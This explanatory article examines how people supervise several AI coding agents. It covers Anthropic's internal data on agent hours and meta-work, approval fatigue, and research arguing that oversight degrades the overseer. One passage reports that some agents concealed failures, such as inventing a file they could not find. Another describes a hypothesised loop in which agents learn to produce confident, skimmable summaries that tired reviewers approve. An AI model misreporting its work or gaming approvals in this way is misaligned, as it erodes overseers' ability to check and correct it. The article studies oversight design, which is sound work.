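Verified successes made up 15% of all novice sessions, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions by users at intermediate level or above. Anthropic compared similar tasks, so experts did not do better simply by picking easier kinds of work. However, the model rated expertise and success from the same transcripts. It distinguished between users who had to correct Claude and users whom Claude had to correct, so how a session went could have influenced both ratings.

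If the difference is real, experts get longer neglect times from the same agent because they give it better instructions. They also have more output to review. At 250 words a minute, an expert would need about 13 minutes to read the output from one prompt and a novice would need less than three, although an expert probably knows better which parts to skip.

### What Anthropic found among its own staff

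The October study draws on employment records, software logs, surveys, calendars and 17 interviews, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report from 华尔街见闻. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the main limit on what agents produce.

This conclusion rests partly on a figure from *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which reports that agents were waiting for a person during about 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions. Such a figure could reflect either an overloaded supervisor or an absent one. Suppose Ella keeps eight agents open and finishes five tasks in an hour, which involve 100 minutes of agent work. The eight sessions add up to 480 minutes, so her agents are waiting 79% of the time, and she has no attention to spare. But if she has one agent that works from one o'clock until five and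 then waits until she comes back at nine the next morning, it also waits 80% of the time, only because she went home. If the measurement includes overnight time, the 80% figure is weak evidence of overload. The reading times are better evidence that attention is scarce.

Hochstein notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A drone that waits may endanger its mission, but an idle coding agent does little harm. It may therefore make sense for Ella to open more sessions than her fan-out, so that one is always waiting when she is free. Mau's larger robot teams likewise got more done even though many of the robots were waiting.

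Extra sessions give the operator more to remember. In a recording titled *cognitive cost*, a speaker describes running four agents on four problems and being "wiped out" by 11 in the morning, even without reviewing everything the agents do. Haldar, another heavy user, found it hard to reconstruct what a day's work with many agents had accomplished, and built a tool that shows all the sessions in one view. These individual accounts can't show how common the problem is.

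By August 2026, the agents that Anthropic's employees directed were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). These ratios exclude fully autonomous agents, and they don't measure fan-out because agents can work at night. For someone with an eight-hour day, 48 agent hours could mean six agents running through the working day or two running around the clock.

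Managing agents has become a task in itself, which the study calls meta-work. Employees have built an agent that sorts requests from other agents, written performance reviews of agents, and set one agent to review another's output. The share of interactive Claude sessions devoted to meta-work rose from 10% to 22%. The share was highest in infrastructure, at 29%. These are shares of sessions, not of employees' working time.

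The time engineers spend managing agents complicates claims about time saved. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) describes a method for estimating how long an engineer would have needed to produce the same results without AI. The method leaves out time spent managing agent sessions, because that work would not exist without the agents. If agents save an engineer four hours of programming but take one hour to manage, the net saving is three hours.

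Anthropic's engineers submitted about five times as many code changes as they had six months earlier. In a comparison of 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who did not, adopters added much more code, and the company deleted or reverted agent-written code no more often than human-written code. Engineers chose when to adopt agents, so adopters may have differed in other ways. The reversal rates are encouraging, but someone has to notice a fault before reverting the code. If people read agent-written code less closely, its faults could survive longer without raising its reversal rate.

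### Requests that all look urgent

A staff member told the researchers that managing agents was like having "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". An engineer compared the agents to children who ask with the same urgency whether they want a juice box opened or have cut a finger.

The rules for ordering a queue depend on how long each job will take and how much harm a delay would do. If three agents report only that they need input, Ella has to open each session to find out, and each switch slows her down. An agent could instead report that it needs a one-minute answer, has nothing else to do until then, and is working on something due today. Hochstein connects the problem to an older paper by Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues on making automation a "team player", which proposed that an agent should model what the people around it are doing. Such an agent could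 hold a minor question until Ella had finished a difficult review.

An agent that sorts other agents' requests could slow Ella down because she would no longer get to know a problem while choosing it. Operators also slowed down when a computer chose which robot they should attend to. A sorted list that shows the reason for each request might help her more than a single pop-up question.

### Approval fatigue

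Many agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, in which users who approve one request after another stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

Experienced users may also relax because the agents have improved. In an interview with the programmer Simon Willison, Cat, who works on Claude Code, recalled reading every permission request "extremely carefully" when the tool came out, and often refusing. Each new model then allowed the team to delegate more. The team may have grown complacent, or it may have responded correctly to better agents. To tell which, a researcher would need to know how often the agents' requests were harmful, as well as how often people approved them.

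One reason for agents to ask less often is that their supervisor has limited time to review requests. Suppose Ella's agents make 200 requests a day, very few of which would do serious harm. If she glances at each for three seconds, she spends ten minutes and catches perhaps 20% of the harmful ones. Reading each one carefully would take 30 seconds, or 100 minutes in total, which she doesn't have.

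Suppose she instead lets the agents do routine things freely and has them ask only about the 20 riskiest actions. She can now spend 30 seconds on each request in the same ten minutes a day. If careful reading catches 90% of harmful requests, and the 20 requests include 80% of the harmful ones, she catches 72% of the total. She does better than before as long as the 20 requests include more than about 22% of the harmful ones, compared with the 10% that a random selection would include.

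Mitchell and colleagues recommend two designs that reduce the number of requests. With bounded autonomy, the operator or organisation specifies in advance what an agent may do without approval. With batch review, the agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together, so the operator can judge related actions side by side.

Batch review suits work that the operator can undo, but it would not suit making payments or deleting customer records, where the harm is done before the review starts. Errors in failed runs tended to start early, so a four-hour batch could contain more than three hours of work built on a mistake. A five-minute batch, however, would bring back the constant interruptions.

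### Whether overseeing agents weakens the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer", starting from the user's double role. Ella, the user, wants her checkout fixed, but she is also supposed to guard against anything harmful the agent might do along the way. The evidence she needs is spread over plans, commands and messages that the agent produces faster than she can read.

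The supervisor therefore relies on shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save time and usually work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests do not cover the fault. Some agents have also concealed failures from their users, for instance by inventing a file they could not find.

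Over time, Ella also writes less code herself, so she gets less practice at the skills she needs to judge the agent's work. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this loss of skill, which is behind the lumberjack effect, as an irony of automation.

Developers use people's approval to train and evaluate agents. A tired user is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. Even if nobody intends it, counting that approval as success will lead agents to produce more such summaries, which encourage even shallower reviews.

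Experiments with earlier automation support the claim that busy people miss failures, but the evidence for the other steps is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues base their claim about skill loss partly on an observational study of doctors who used AI in colonoscopies and on measurements of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither task resembles supervising four coding agents, so these studies can't show how fast a programmer's skills would fade. The training loop is a hypothesis, which Mitchell and colleagues call "potential". A researcher could test it by training one agent on approvals from the start of people's shifts and another on approvals from the end, then measuring how many errors fresh reviewers miss in each agent's work.

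One objection that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for users to catch up. The difference between results and actions explains why an agent's mistakes may do more harm, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to catch them.

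Better logs and explanations would only partly solve the problem of supervising several AI agents. Explanations can be wrong, can make people trust an agent too much, and do nothing about long hours of reviewing.

A third objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers have made agents reliably follow people's intentions. They reply that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now, and that approvals from worn-out users are a poor basis for making agents reliable. They don't really answer a weaker version of the objection, which is that the best rate of checking falls as agents make fewer errors. In the formula used for Robot 4, cutting the fault rate to a quarter doubles the best interval between checks, so an operator who checks a better agent half as often has not necessarily become worse at the job.

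### What more careful oversight would cost

Some remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose deliberately slow people down. For example, Ella could write down how she would fix the fault before seeing the agent's solution, so it doesn't anchor her judgement. If this took two minutes per task, her interaction time would rise from 12 minutes to 14, and she would finish 4.3 tasks an hour instead of five. The delay may be worthwhile for a change to the payment system, but hardly for a spelling correction. Users also tend to dislike systems that reduce over-reliance, so a company that asks people which design they prefer may end up with one that does less to reduce it.

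Planting known errors in agents' work would measure what share of them a supervisor catches, which ordinary usage data cannot. If a company planted 20 errors and Ella caught 12, her reviews would be catching roughly 60% of mistakes like those. Falling review times are harder to interpret, because they could mean that she has stopped reading or that the agents' work has become easier to check. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge performance.

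They also suggest breaks, rotating people between tasks, and regular practice without AI. These take working time too, but they address fatigue and lost skill directly, which a better approval screen would not. A company would undermine all of these measures if it judged staff by how much agent output they approve.

### Which models researchers have tested on AI

The calculations for Ella use the fan-out formula, the queueing rules and the models of visual sampling, which come from work on robots and instrument dials. Anthropic's study measured waiting and agent hours but did not test whether any formula predicts how many agents a person can run well.

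Researchers have tested models of trust more directly with AI, notably in Biswas and colleagues' experiment. But its participants received one answer at a time from one AI, so they did not have to divide their attention among agents working in parallel. For complacency and loss of situation awareness, Mitchell and colleagues start from research on older automation and add self-reports and studies of developers.

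Coding agents should be easier to study than robots because the software can log every prompt, action and pause. A researcher could see from a log that Ella left an agent alone for 20 minutes, but to calculate neglect time, they would also have to find when the work first went wrong, as Wang and colleagues tried to do for their failed runs. To test Perkins's newer version of fan-out, the researcher would have to ask Ella how long she expected an agent to manage without her before she turned to the next one.
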